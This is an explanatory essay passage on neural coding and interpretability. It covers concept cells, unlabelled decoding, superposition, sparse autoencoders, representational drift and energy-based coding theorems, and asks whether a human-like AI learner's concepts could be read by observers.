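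But the influence ran from the thought to the cell. A computer, not the patient's brain, turned the firing into a clearer picture of Jennifer Aniston. If someone had silenced the neuron, the picture would have stopped improving, but the patient might have gone on thinking about her without difficulty. The feedback also makes the result slightly harder to interpret. Seeing the picture clear would have made the neuron fire more, so some of the later spikes were responses to the screen.

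The only evidence about what happens when concept cells are removed is crude and comes from surgery such as H.M.'s. His operation removed far more than concept cells, so we can't tell from it what those cells in particular contribute.

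## Can a code be read by someone who does not know its contents?

In almost all of these studies, the experimenters knew what they were looking for. They chose the pictures, labelled the frames of a film or hid a rule in a task, and then checked whether neural activity matched. An observer who wants to find out what a brain represents beyond what anyone has thought to test has no such labels, and so needs a code that can be read without them.

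### A variable that nobody labelled

Three invented neurons, P, Q and R, respond to film scenes. Each scene is set in a kitchen or a garden, by day or by night, and in half of the scenes somebody is lying. Let k be 1 for a kitchen, d be 1 for daytime and u be 1 for an untruth, and let each be 0 otherwise. In spikes per second, the neurons fire at

P = 8k + 8d

Q = 8d + 8u

R = 8k + 8u

| Scene | P | Q | R | P + R − Q |
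|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, day, no lie | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Kitchen, day, lie | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Kitchen, night, no lie | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Kitchen, night, lie | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Garden, day, no lie | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Garden, day, lie | 8 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Garden, night, no lie | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Garden, night, lie | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The observer has labelled the place and the time of day but has never thought about lies. A decoder trained on the place labels can learn P + R − Q, which is 16 in every kitchen and 0 in every garden. A second decoder, trained on the time labels, can use P + Q − R to separate day from night just as well. Both decoders are right every time, and their scores give the observer no hint that the neurons carry anything else.

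The only clue is the variation that the labels don't explain. In kitchens by day, the three rates are sometimes 16, 8 and 8, and sometimes all 16. If all eight kinds of scene are equally common, a third of the variation in firing is unrelated to place or time. In a real recording, the observer could easily dismiss that third as noise. The eight variables that Posani and colleagues used for their mice left most of a typical neuron's variation unexplained, and it is unclear how much of that was noise.

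The observer can also ignore the labels and look at the shape of the data, as in the first film example. With three neurons, the scenes form eight clumps at the corners of a slanted box, which has three sets of parallel edges. Two of these sets match the labels, so the third reveals another yes-or-no variable that the observer has not yet named.

With a thousand neurons, nobody can see the box, so an algorithm has to find its edges. Principal component analysis, which Chang and Tsao used to describe faces, finds the direction in which the points vary most. Here that direction is P + Q + R, which equals 16(k + d + u). It reflects how many of the three things are true of a scene, a quantity English has no word for. The method fails because its directions must be at right angles to one another, whereas the edges of this box meet at 60 degrees. Independent component analysis finds directions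 whose values vary independently, so it would find all three variables.

An algorithm without labels would find lying and location as separate variables only because lies are as common in kitchens as in gardens. If people lied in every kitchen and never in a garden, no algorithm could use the recordings to tell the two variables apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that unlabelled methods can't reliably separate features that always occur together without added assumptions.

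### More features than neurons

Both of these methods return at most as many directions as there are neurons, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If the code uses superposition, it stores more features than there are neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activity space, so neither method can return a separate direction for every feature.

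Suppose two neurons, S and T, have to signal three things. A piano makes them fire at 10 and 0, a dog at 0 and 10, and rain at 7 and 7. Three readouts can tell these apart. S exceeds 8 only for the piano, T exceeds 8 only for the dog, and S + T exceeds 12 only for rain. The scheme fails when a piano and a dog appear together, because both neurons then fire at 10 and the third readout wrongly indicates rain. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely present at the same time. Most things a person knows about are absent from most scenes, so this condition is easy to meet.

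The number of neurons needed to read a code depends on the method used to read it. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that has to recover every possible combination of n active features needs a number of neurons that grows almost as fast as n². A method that searches for a small set of features consistent with the activity needs a number roughly proportional to n. An outsider with a computer might therefore recover features that a simple downstream neuron could not, so recovering a feature does not show that the brain uses it.

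Neuron S fires for pianos and for rain, so a physiologist would say it has mixed selectivity. But superposition and the nonlinear mixing that Fusi and his colleagues argue for solve almost opposite problems. Superposition reduces the number of neurons needed by having each feature add its own fixed pattern, which occasionally causes confusion when features coincide. Nonlinear mixing uses extra neurons, like the third neuron in the fruit problem, which carried no new information but let a linear readout respond to a mismatch between breath and fruit.

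Neurons P, Q and R each have two meanings, but there are as many neurons as variables, and none of them responds specifically to a combination. An observer who finds that a neuron responds to several unrelated things cannot tell from that alone which of these codes the brain is using.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The best-known way to look for features in superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a small artificial network that describes each pattern of activity with a few entries from a long list. It has two parts. The encoder takes the recorded activity x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a constant b to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero:

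z = max(0, Wx + b)

The layer z has more units than there are recorded neurons, often many times more. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from z:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the pattern that one unit contributes when it is active, and c is a constant. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize the following total, averaged over the recorded patterns. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the same formula in slightly different notation.

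|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity in the middle layer and is weighted by λ.

For neurons S and T, three units are enough. If s and t are the two firing rates, the encoder can be

z₁ = max(0, (s − t)/10)

z₂ = max(0, (t − s)/10)

z₃ = max(0, (s + t − 10)/4)

A piano gives (1, 0, 0), a dog gives (0, 1, 0) and rain gives (0, 0, 1). The decoder, with columns (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), rebuilds all three patterns exactly. Two units that copied S and T could also rebuild all three, but rain would then activate both units at 0.7, for a total of 1.4 instead of 1. The penalty therefore favours the list with a separate entry for rain, although nobody labelled any scene as rainy.

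The same preference can mislead. When a piano and a dog appear together, z₁ and z₂ are both 0 and z₃ is 2.5, so the network outputs "heavy rain".

Training can also lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. Halving every unit's activity and doubling every column of D cuts the penalty in half but leaves the output unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this problem, which designers avoid by fixing the length of the columns. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the most active units for each pattern.

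The last step is to name the units. A person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a unit most, proposes a description and checks it against new inputs. The observer needs words only after the search, and can notice a unit that none of those words describe.

The idea came partly from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a sparse code for natural images contains units much like the edge-detecting neurons of the visual cortex. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, notes in a footnote that the neurons in that original work were the sparse features that explained the images, whereas researchers now treat neurons as the data and look for the features that explain them.

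### Searching brain recordings without labels

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to brains in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They reanalysed recordings from monkey inferotemporal cortex, including those from the 449 sites that Vinken and colleagues had tested with faces and other objects. Their main method was simpler than a sparse autoencoder. An algorithm grouped pictures that had produced similar patterns of activity, and they used each group's average pattern as a direction.

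Comparing directions with single neurons required a measure of how easy each was to interpret. A computer was given the nine pictures that drove a neuron or direction most, then chose which of two new pictures looked more like them. The more often it chose the picture that produced the stronger response, the easier the neuron or direction was judged to interpret. Directions scored higher than single neurons, and some corresponded to faces, keyboard keys, round objects or written characters.

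Klindt and colleagues found the same in 159 neurons from the anterior medial face patch. Irina Higgins and colleagues had used those recordings to argue that single neurons encode separate, interpretable features of faces. The directions Klindt's group found matched such features even better than the neurons did.

They suggest that the brain might use superposition, but the evidence for that is weaker. Directions would also be easier to interpret than single neurons in a code like that of P, Q and R, which has no superposition. When the group ran the same analysis on untrained artificial networks, a control that is impossible in a monkey, directions were again easier to interpret than single units. Some of the advantage may therefore come from similarities among the pictures, not from anything a brain or network has learned.

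Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) have since run a much larger search in *BrainExplore*, using functional MRI recordings of eight people who had each seen about 10,000 photographs. They trained sparse autoencoders and three older methods on the brain activity alone. Language models then described what the pictures that most activated each pattern had in common. These descriptions produced about 1,300 candidate concepts, and the group scored how consistently each concept appeared among a pattern's top pictures.

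| Method | Concepts found, measured scans only | Concepts found, with predicted scans added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| Principal components | 20 | 78 |
| Independent components | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

The figures are averages per person, and a score of 0.5 out of 1 counted as found. The concepts included surfing, open mouths, bent knees and stone architecture, which are much more specific than the usual division into face, body and place regions. In one region that responds to bodies, 61% of the concepts were consistent across all eight people.

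The second column needs some caution because the predicted scans came from an artificial network that estimates how a brain would respond to pictures the person never saw. Adding these scans raised the count for independent components from 11 to 207, and some of what the methods found may be structure in that network. Each voxel, the small cube of tissue that a scanner measures, also combines signals from a great many neurons. A pattern scores well only if the language models can describe it, so the search would miss anything the brain represents that has no name. Wasserman and colleagues say that targeted experiments are needed to confirm the new concepts.

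Work on recordings from neurons is at an earlier stage. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) added a sparse autoencoder to an artificial network that predicted what mice were seeing from activity in their visual cortex. The autoencoder's units were more selective than the network's original units, with the median unit responding to 40% of the combinations of stripe direction and flicker rate instead of 90%. But the researchers needed the stimulus labels to find out what each unit stood for. The units also describe the artificial network, which may not organise the information as the mouse's brain does.

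Other groups have applied sparse methods to the recordings themselves. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* reports that an earlier analysis of motor cortex required an informed guess about which components of a movement mattered at which moment, and that a sparse method removed that need. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a tool called DUNL that has separated distinct responses in the thalamus, the olfactory cortex and dopamine-releasing fibres. The institute then asks whether these are the true components, which can't be determined from recordings alone because nobody has a list of the true components to check against.

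To interpret brain scans of eight people listening to speech, Lepori (2026) and two co-authors instead used features that sparse autoencoders had found in a language model. This gives the observer a large, ready-made set of features to look for, but it can only reveal what the brain and the language model have in common.

### What the method finds in artificial networks

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network and run as many inputs through it as they like, so these methods should work best there. By 2024, sparse autoencoders had extracted millions of features from commercial language models, including many that were easy to name. Much of the research since then has been about how useful those features are.

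A feature's label can have unexpected exceptions. The penalty is lower when one unit represents a combination than when two units represent its parts. In the film example, a single unit for "kitchen by day" can replace two active units whenever that scene appears, and the general "kitchen" unit may then stop responding by day. Researchers call this absorption. Shi and colleagues report that a newer design, which forces the first units on the list to reconstruct the activity without the rest, cut one measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05. They also describe features that a list of straight directions can represent only in pieces, such as the circle around which some language models seem to arrange the days of the week.

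The features also depend on the method. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, changing just the random starting weights, and found that the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) notes that some designs are more consistent than others, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can function well without yielding reproducible features.

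Good scores are not much reassurance either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) agrees with what Klindt's group saw in untrained image networks. Shi and colleagues describe another control in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

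Theory explains some of the difficulty. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that an observer can recover hidden variables from fewer measurements if few variables are active at once and no two sparse combinations produce the same pattern. The piano and the dog break the second condition, because together they produce the same pattern as heavy rain. Even in simulations that met both conditions, the features found without labels had an average correlation of only about 0.86 with the true ones when one variable was active at a time. The match was notably worse when more were active.

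A simpler approach is to check whether some single units already stand for concepts. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, tried this with TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of emergency patients and compared each unit with the patients' diagnostic codes. The highest score was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means a unit is associated with only one code. The best match was statistically significant in only two of the four prediction tasks, and most units were not selective. This search also needed labels, so it would have missed a unit that stood for something outside the diagnostic codes.

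Defenders have a reasonable reply to much of this. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for using the method to find concepts nobody has listed, and two runs don't have to produce the same list for that. A feature that appears in only one run can still suggest a hypothesis, which can be tested on new data. In the film example, one run that pointed the observer to the lies would be enough. The reply doesn't help someone who wants a complete inventory, because a new run may always add something.

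### Features that the system may not use

A feature can be real and easy to name without mattering to the system. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training objective of image-recognition networks that rewarded or penalised selectivity. A unit is selective if it responds more strongly to one class of image than to others. In one network, the penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, it cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by only two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity made the networks worse.

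The most selective directions the researchers could find also became less selective, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity from single units to directions. Networks that perform about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how easily an observer can read them. The experiment shows that a network can learn without selective units, but a network that has them may still use them. Leavitt and Morcos also caution that they tested only image classification.

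Researchers have to change a feature to find out whether a trained system uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which 593 of an autoencoder's units clustered around one direction in a language model's activity, because the activity varied so much along it. Disrupting that direction hardly changed the model's output. An autoencoder trained to preserve the output as well as the activity had two units for it. Researchers routinely run such tests on artificial networks, but when they stimulate a brain, they can rarely choose a direction in the activity of a population of neurons.

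Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a broader objection in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in early Apple and Atari machines, while it ran three video games, and treated its 3,510 transistors as if they were neurons. Some transistors had tuning curves for the brightness of the pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in producing it. Removing certain transistors stopped only *Donkey Kong*, but those transistors carried out basic operations that the game happened to need and were not specialised for it. A method that used no labels found patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read and write signals, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already knew how the chip worked.

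One reply is that evolution and learning may give brains more meaningful parts than engineers give chips, but there is little evidence for this either way. A better reply is that people do understand the 6502. Enthusiasts reconstructed its wiring from photographs, and engineers can explain what each part does, although the chip could not be understood from its activity alone.

The study also suggests the sensible rule of trying a method first on a system where the answer is already known. *A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* does this with artificial data and recovers the features built into the data. This test is necessary, but it is easy to pass if the data already have the sparse structure that the method assumes.

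### Labels that expire

Even a correct label may not last, because the neurons that respond to a thing can change over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. This is called representational drift. In 2013, Yaniv Ziv and colleagues reported that when mice repeatedly explored a familiar place, only 15% to 25% of the hippocampal neurons that represented it on one day also did so on another. Those neurons kept their preferred locations, so an observer's labels for them would still have been correct, but most of the labelled neurons would have been silent.

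Drift can also make a label wrong. Suppose neuron Q takes over P's role overnight, R takes over Q's, and P takes over R's. The three neurons still carry the same information, and the box has the same shape. But P + R − Q, which used to detect kitchens, now equals 16u, so the observer's kitchen decoder now detects lies. The observer could not tell from its output that this had changed.

The usual reply is that the pattern across the population may be more stable than its individual members. Klindt and colleagues found some support for this in human brain scans, where responses along the directions they identified were more consistent across two sessions than the responses of single voxels. But they carried each direction over by using the same 88 pictures in both sessions, and averaging over many voxels reduces noise, which could also make responses more consistent. Their result doesn't show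 that an observer could follow a drifting code without repeating stimuli.

In the film example, the shape of the box can't show which edge is which, because all its edges have the same length and meet at the same angles. To find out, the observer would have to show the person a few of the old scenes again. With concept cells, whose responses can last for days, the observer may need to do this less, but patients rarely keep their electrodes long enough for anyone to check.

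## Would a human-like learner with our concepts be readable inside?

The builders of a human-like learner could record the activity of every unit in it. But they couldn't infer how it stores its concepts just from its human-like behaviour, because very different codes can produce the same behaviour.

### Identical behaviour from a rotated code

Suppose a learner has two units. The activity of one, x, measures how strongly a scene suggests that Ana is present, and the activity of the other, y, how strongly it suggests a kitchen. Each varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the two are independent. An observer could soon label both units. Now replace them with two units whose activities are

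u = (x + y)/√2

v = (y − x)/√2

On a plot of one unit's activity against the other's, this rotates every point by 45 degrees. The rotation loses no information, since x = (u − v)/√2 and y = (u + v)/√2. A later stage that computed w₁x + w₂y can get the same total by giving u the weight (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and v the weight (w₂ − w₁)/√2. The learner behaves exactly as before, but neither unit means "Ana" or "kitchen". An empty kitchen and Ana in a garden produce the same u, and v measures how much stronger the evidence is for a kitchen than for Ana.

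Any other angle would work too, so an observer can't learn from behaviour alone whether single units carry labels. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, distinguish the geometry of a code, which rotation doesn't change, from its modularity, which depends on how the code lines up with individual neurons. Behaviour doesn't determine the geometry either. If a unit's activity doubles and its outgoing weight halves, the output stays the same but the distances between the codes for different scenes change. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that two-layer linear networks can behave similarly with dissimilar codes, or differently with similar ones.

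### Why the brain may not be free to rotate

In the rotated code, v is negative whenever a scene suggests Ana more than a kitchen. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so a brain using this code would have to add a baseline of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to v.

That baseline uses energy. A common stand-in for energy use is the average squared activity, summed over neurons. For x and y it is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The rotation itself doesn't change this, because u² + v² always equals x² + y². But v averages zero, so the baseline adds its own square, 1/2, which raises the rotated code's total by 75%, to 7/6.

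The rotated code's energy penalty is much larger for rare concepts. If Ana and kitchens each appear in one scene in 100, at full strength or not at all, the readable code uses 0.02 units of energy and the rotated one uses 0.52, because one of the rotated code's neurons has to keep firing at its baseline even when neither Ana nor a kitchen is present.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that the variables are independent, have the same variance σ² and range from a below their average to a above it. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus a baseline, and can't be negative. The total variance of the neurons, C, is fixed, since otherwise the cheapest code would be silence. The lowest possible energy for a given set of weights is then

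(1 + a²/σ²)C + a²S

where S measures mixing. To find S, take each neuron, multiply the sizes of its weights on every two different variables, double the products and add everything up. S is zero only if no neuron depends on more than one variable, so the cheapest codes are exactly the ones without mixing. In the example, a is 1/2, σ² is 1/12 and C is 1/6, which makes the first term 2/3. S is 0 for the original neurons and 2 for the rotated ones, which gives the extra 1/2.

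A second theorem covers a network that receives only mixtures of the variables and has to reproduce those mixtures. The result is the same if the mixing keeps the variables at right angles and the total strength of the readout is fixed. Whittington and colleagues suggest that this could explain grandmother cells, though only for concepts that a later stage reads out.

Jacob Zavatone-Veth noticed that the published version of the second theorem was wrong because it did not require each neuron's activity to be a weighted sum. The corrected paper includes a counterexample with two variables that range from −1 to 1. A pair of neurons encodes each of two rotated mixtures of these variables, with one neuron firing for positive values and the other for negative values. Every neuron mixes both variables, but none needs a baseline, and the energy is 2/3, half that of the best weighted-sum code with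 the same readout strength. Splitting the original variables in the same way would use the same energy, so saving energy does not favor the readable code in this case.

Rare concepts narrow this loophole. A split version of the rotated code for Ana and kitchens would match the readable code's energy use of 0.02, but it would need three neurons instead of two and 50% more readout strength (the sum of the squared weights). *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) also shows that splitting a single variable saves energy only if the variable is not zero too often. The limit is about 43% of the time for a variable whose other values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and most concepts are absent from far more scenes than that.

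Zhou and Klindt reach a similar result with a different model. Its variables are non-negative and usually small, and a network with exactly as many neurons as variables learns to classify things. The best code then has to be a weighted sum of the variables, and requiring non-negative activity and low energy use makes each neuron represent a single variable. With fewer neurons than variables, the best code is no longer a weighted sum and distorts the variables.

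If brains settle on such codes, the easily interpreted neurons in one brain should have close counterparts in another. Zhou and Klindt found this tendency in all twelve comparisons between image-recognition networks. In recordings of 58 and 110 neurons from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques, the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.16, and neither was significant. The theory gives a good reason why brains might have concept cells, but these recordings give it little support.

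### When the cheapest code is a mixed one

Real concepts are rarely independent. Food is often found in kitchens, and Ana may spend most of her time in one. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether concepts get separate neurons depends less on how correlated they are than on whether their extreme combinations ever occur.

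Take two uncorrelated variables that range from −1 to 1, and a neuron that adds them. If both are sometimes at −1 together, the neuron needs a baseline of 2, whose square is 4. Two separate neurons need baselines of 1 each, and their squares add up to only 2, so separate neurons are cheaper. But if the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1 and becomes the cheaper choice. Removing a single extreme data point can be enough to tip the best code from separate to mixed. (This assumes a network that reproduces every case perfectly. One that tolerates some error ignores very rare cases.)

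The theory explains a puzzle about grid cells, the entorhinal neurons that help track position. In one experiment, rewards stayed in the same places all day, and the cells' firing shifted towards them. In another, the animals sometimes foraged for rewards scattered at random, and the cells continued to code only space. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, but only the random scattering made every combination of the two possible. Simulated networks likewise mixed the two variables only when every room they experienced had fixed rewards.

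Many human concepts are nested, which is a problem for an observer who hopes to find a separate neuron for each word inside a learner. Suppose 30 of 100 scenes contain an animal, and in 10 of those the animal is a dog. If a "dog" neuron and an "animal" neuron each fire at 1 when their concept is present, their squared activities add up to 40. The squared activities of a "dog" neuron and an "animals other than dogs" neuron total only 30, and a later stage can recover "animal" by adding the two. Because "dog but not animal" never occurs, the condition that Dorrell and colleagues derived implies that the best code would mix these two variables at least in part, so a label like "animal" would fail for dogs.

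*Convex Efficient Coding* is more encouraging. In the example with x and y, some points lie on each axis of the plot, so any rotation pushes part of the activity below zero. Dorrell and colleagues prove that if neurons' tuning curves differ enough in this sense, every equally good code contains the same neurons in a different order. Two neurons that prefer neighbouring places and often fire together can fail to meet this condition, because their activity can be rotated slightly without going below zero. The proof applies only to optimal codes, and nobody knows how close the brain's codes are to optimal.

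### Which constraints an artificial learner would share

Many artificial networks use rectified units, which replace negative values with zero. Engineers routinely penalise large weights during training, but less often penalise activity. Whittington and colleagues trained a small network with all three constraints on mixtures of six independent variables, and it developed a separate sub-network for each variable. When they left out any one constraint, the units stayed mixed. When they distorted the inputs nonlinearly, the early layers of a deeper network stayed mixed and the later ones separated the variables, so an observer might do best to look near the output.

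But widely used language models carry most of their information between layers as values that can be negative, and these constraints don't favour one rotation of those values over another.

Unreliable connections may also limit which codes a brain can use. Braun and colleagues find that networks whose behaviour survives random changes to their weights have much less freedom in how they represent things. A computer stores its weights exactly, so this limit would apply to an artificial learner only if engineers added noise. Even then, the noise would restrict the geometry of the learner's representations but not necessarily their rotation relative to individual units.

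A human-like learner shares the brain's learning principles, but not necessarily its energy limits or its restriction to nonnegative firing rates. Its builders therefore partly decide whether its individual units correspond to concepts. Training it on many tasks, as Johnston and Fusi did with their networks, might make its code more orderly but would not make single units correspond to concepts.

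### A world model without labels

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls this kind of learner brain-like artificial general intelligence, and by his definition it could do anything intelligent that people can. He estimates that more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, "learns from scratch", meaning that its signals are useless at first and become useful only through learning. Genes supply the learning algorithms and the large-scale wiring, but not the knowledge. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which do not learn from scratch, supply drives such as hunger and the aversion to pain.

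On this account, the learner's knowledge of the world ends up in an enormous structure that nobody designed or labelled. Byrnes points out that the same difficulty arises in evolution. Genes can't make an animal want descendants by wiring a reward to that concept, because they contain no information about which neurons will come to represent it.

Some psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, reject learning from scratch and hold that the cortex has innate modules. But even if evolution did set aside a patch of cortex for faces, it can't have prepared a neuron for Halle Berry. Innate modules would help an observer locate some kinds of information, but the observer would still have to find out what most individual neurons represent.

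In January 2026 Byrnes revised his series on brain-like AGI and added a warning against expecting interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, to make such systems safe. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes four problems. People may never understand some of what a system learns, such as the thousands of unspoken habits that make a salesperson charming. If understanding one learned entry takes careful study, understanding millions will take far too much work. The system keeps learning, so the work is never finished. A company that keeps pausing its system to inspect it will lose to one that doesn't. Byrnes thinks these problems would remain even if a brain-like system turned out to be easier to interpret than a language model. He supports interpretability research but not relying on it alone.

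### What shared concepts and full access add

The hopeful case starts from the concepts that the learner and its observers share, since each one gives the observers a label to search with. In the rotated code, x is a weighted sum of u and v plus a constant, so three suitable labelled scenes are enough to work out how to read Ana's presence if there is no noise. A learner with a million units might need a million labelled scenes, or far fewer if its activity is orderly. Showing a million scenes would be impractical with a patient but not with a machine.

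Observers can also alter any unit or combination of units and see what changes. They can inspect the connections as well, which is why Ostojic and Fusi call artificial networks "fully observable". If a later stage subtracts one unit's activity from another's, observers can see this in the weights.

Some people hope to go further and build that order into the model. Quanta Magazine suggested in September 2025 that robust world models could make AI systems easier to interpret. *Research Agenda*, a proposal for world models that are not part of any agent, aims for one that is powerful but also well structured and easy to interpret. Both describe what researchers would like to have, without showing that a learner would develop it on its own.

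Full access helps with some of Byrnes's problems more than others. Language models can already propose and check labels, and at one second per entry, one machine would finish a million entries in under 12 days. Some of the labels would be wrong, though (10,000 of them at a 1% error rate). Continual learning is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because observers can copy the learner every night and run their labelled scenes on the copy while the original carries on. They would notice if the code for kitchens had changed, but would miss any concept the learner had formed that day. Shared labels also don't help with the salesperson's habits, which even the salesperson can't name.

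Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that the learner has our concepts, that observers could recover them from its activity, and that observers would notice the concepts it has that we lack. Each can be true while another is false, so each needs its own test.

### Testing whether the learner has the concept

Good performance is weak evidence that a learner has our concepts, because it can often succeed with simpler rules instead. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* gives the example of OthelloGPT, a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. It learned rules such as "if B4 has not come up before A4, then B4 is empty", which works for many games but not all. A person who understands the board would not need such a rule.

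A test of whether a learner has our concept of a kitchen should concentrate on scenes where using the concept and using a likely substitute, such as white tiles, would give different answers. If the presence of white tiles matches the presence of a kitchen in 95% of scenes, only about five in a hundred random scenes can show which one the learner is using. A better test would show a hundred kitchens without white tiles and a hundred white-tiled bathrooms, along with doubtful cases such as a camping stove in a tent. The learner has our concept if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another and is unsure about the same cases.

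A learner could resemble humans on one concept and not on another. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) compares how brain activity in five people and activity in artificial networks change as things differ along particular dimensions. Scores are relative to shuffled data, and lower means a closer match. The difference between living and non-living things scored 0.39, while dimensions such as whether something can be held or is metal scored about 0.73. The study compares activity, not behaviour, but it suggests that calling a learner "human-like" overall would hide large differences between concepts.

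*No World Model, No General AI* describes a proof from Google DeepMind that any agent able to reach a wide range of goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment, and that others can recover this model from the agent's choices. An observer could use the recovered model to learn what the agent expects to happen. But the model would be the same for the original code and the rotated one, so the observer couldn't use it to find where in the agent that expectation is.

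### Testing whether observers can recover it

Observers would first test whether a decoder for kitchens also works on kinds of input left out of its training, such as cartoons and written descriptions. As controls, they would repeat the test with an untrained copy of the network and with arbitrary groups of scenes in place of kitchens.

Next they would change the activity along the direction they had found. To make the learner slightly surer that Ana is present (x up by 0.1) without affecting the kitchen, they would raise u by 0.07 and lower v by 0.07. If the direction is right, everything the learner does about Ana should shift, with no change in what it does about kitchens. Repeating the test after another week of learning would show whether the result still holds.

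A learner can pass this test and still not be readable cell by cell. To check for that, observers would change one unit at a time, as in the earlier stimulation example. If each change affected only one concept, the code would be close to the kind that Whittington and colleagues expect from an energy-efficient brain. A learner can also fail the original test because, for example, a second copy of the concept elsewhere in the network takes over. Observers who can alter every unit would have to look for such copies before concluding that the direction doesn't matter.

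This claim has the best prospects. If a learner acts on a concept, some later stage of processing must extract it from the learner's internal activity, and observers who can see every connection can study how that stage does it. The difficulty is finding the concept early enough to be useful, before the learner's behaviour reveals it.

### Testing whether anyone would notice a concept that people lack

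Byrnes expects the world models of advanced systems to include ideas that no human has had and that people could understand only after years of study, if ever. In *Conclusion*, the last post of his series, he proposes that researchers build the largest human-readable world model they can and use it to help interpret others. This would help with everything another model shares with the readable one, and researchers would at least know to look at the parts that don't match.

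Units that don't match a known concept are hard to interpret, though. In one simulation by Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, a network tracked three objects with separate units for each. Because the objects' positions were correlated, an experimenter who knew about only two of them would have concluded that the third object's units had mixed selectivity for the other two. An unknown concept can therefore look like ordinary mixed selectivity for known ones.

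Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that a language model designed to be interpretable learned thousands of concepts that its developers had not trained it to learn. These are the company's findings about its own product. People can recognise the concepts once they see them, so the findings are evidence about concepts missing from the developers' list, not about concepts alien to humans.

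A fair test would need three teams. The first builds 20 learners in invented worlds and tosses a coin for each to decide whether its world contains a hidden variable, such as whether a plant is poisonous, which it becomes three days after a certain insect visits it. The second team gets the scenes, the behaviour and complete recordings, but no list of variables. It has to identify the learners that have acquired an extra variable and supply a detector for it that works on new scenes. Guessing would get 15 or more of the 20 right only about 2% of the time. The third team should try the same task without the recordings, because a clever observer might work out the poison from the behaviour alone. The difference between the second and third teams' results would measure what reading the code adds.

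The hidden variable in such a test is still one that the builders thought of. A harder test would use a concept that some people have but the searchers don't. For example, the learner could train on X-rays, people who know no medicine could do the searching, and radiologists could judge whether they had found anything real. Nobody could make that judgment if the concept were one that no person has. The searchers could still show that their detector predicts the learner's behavior, and that altering the activity changes that behavior, without being able to say what they had detected.
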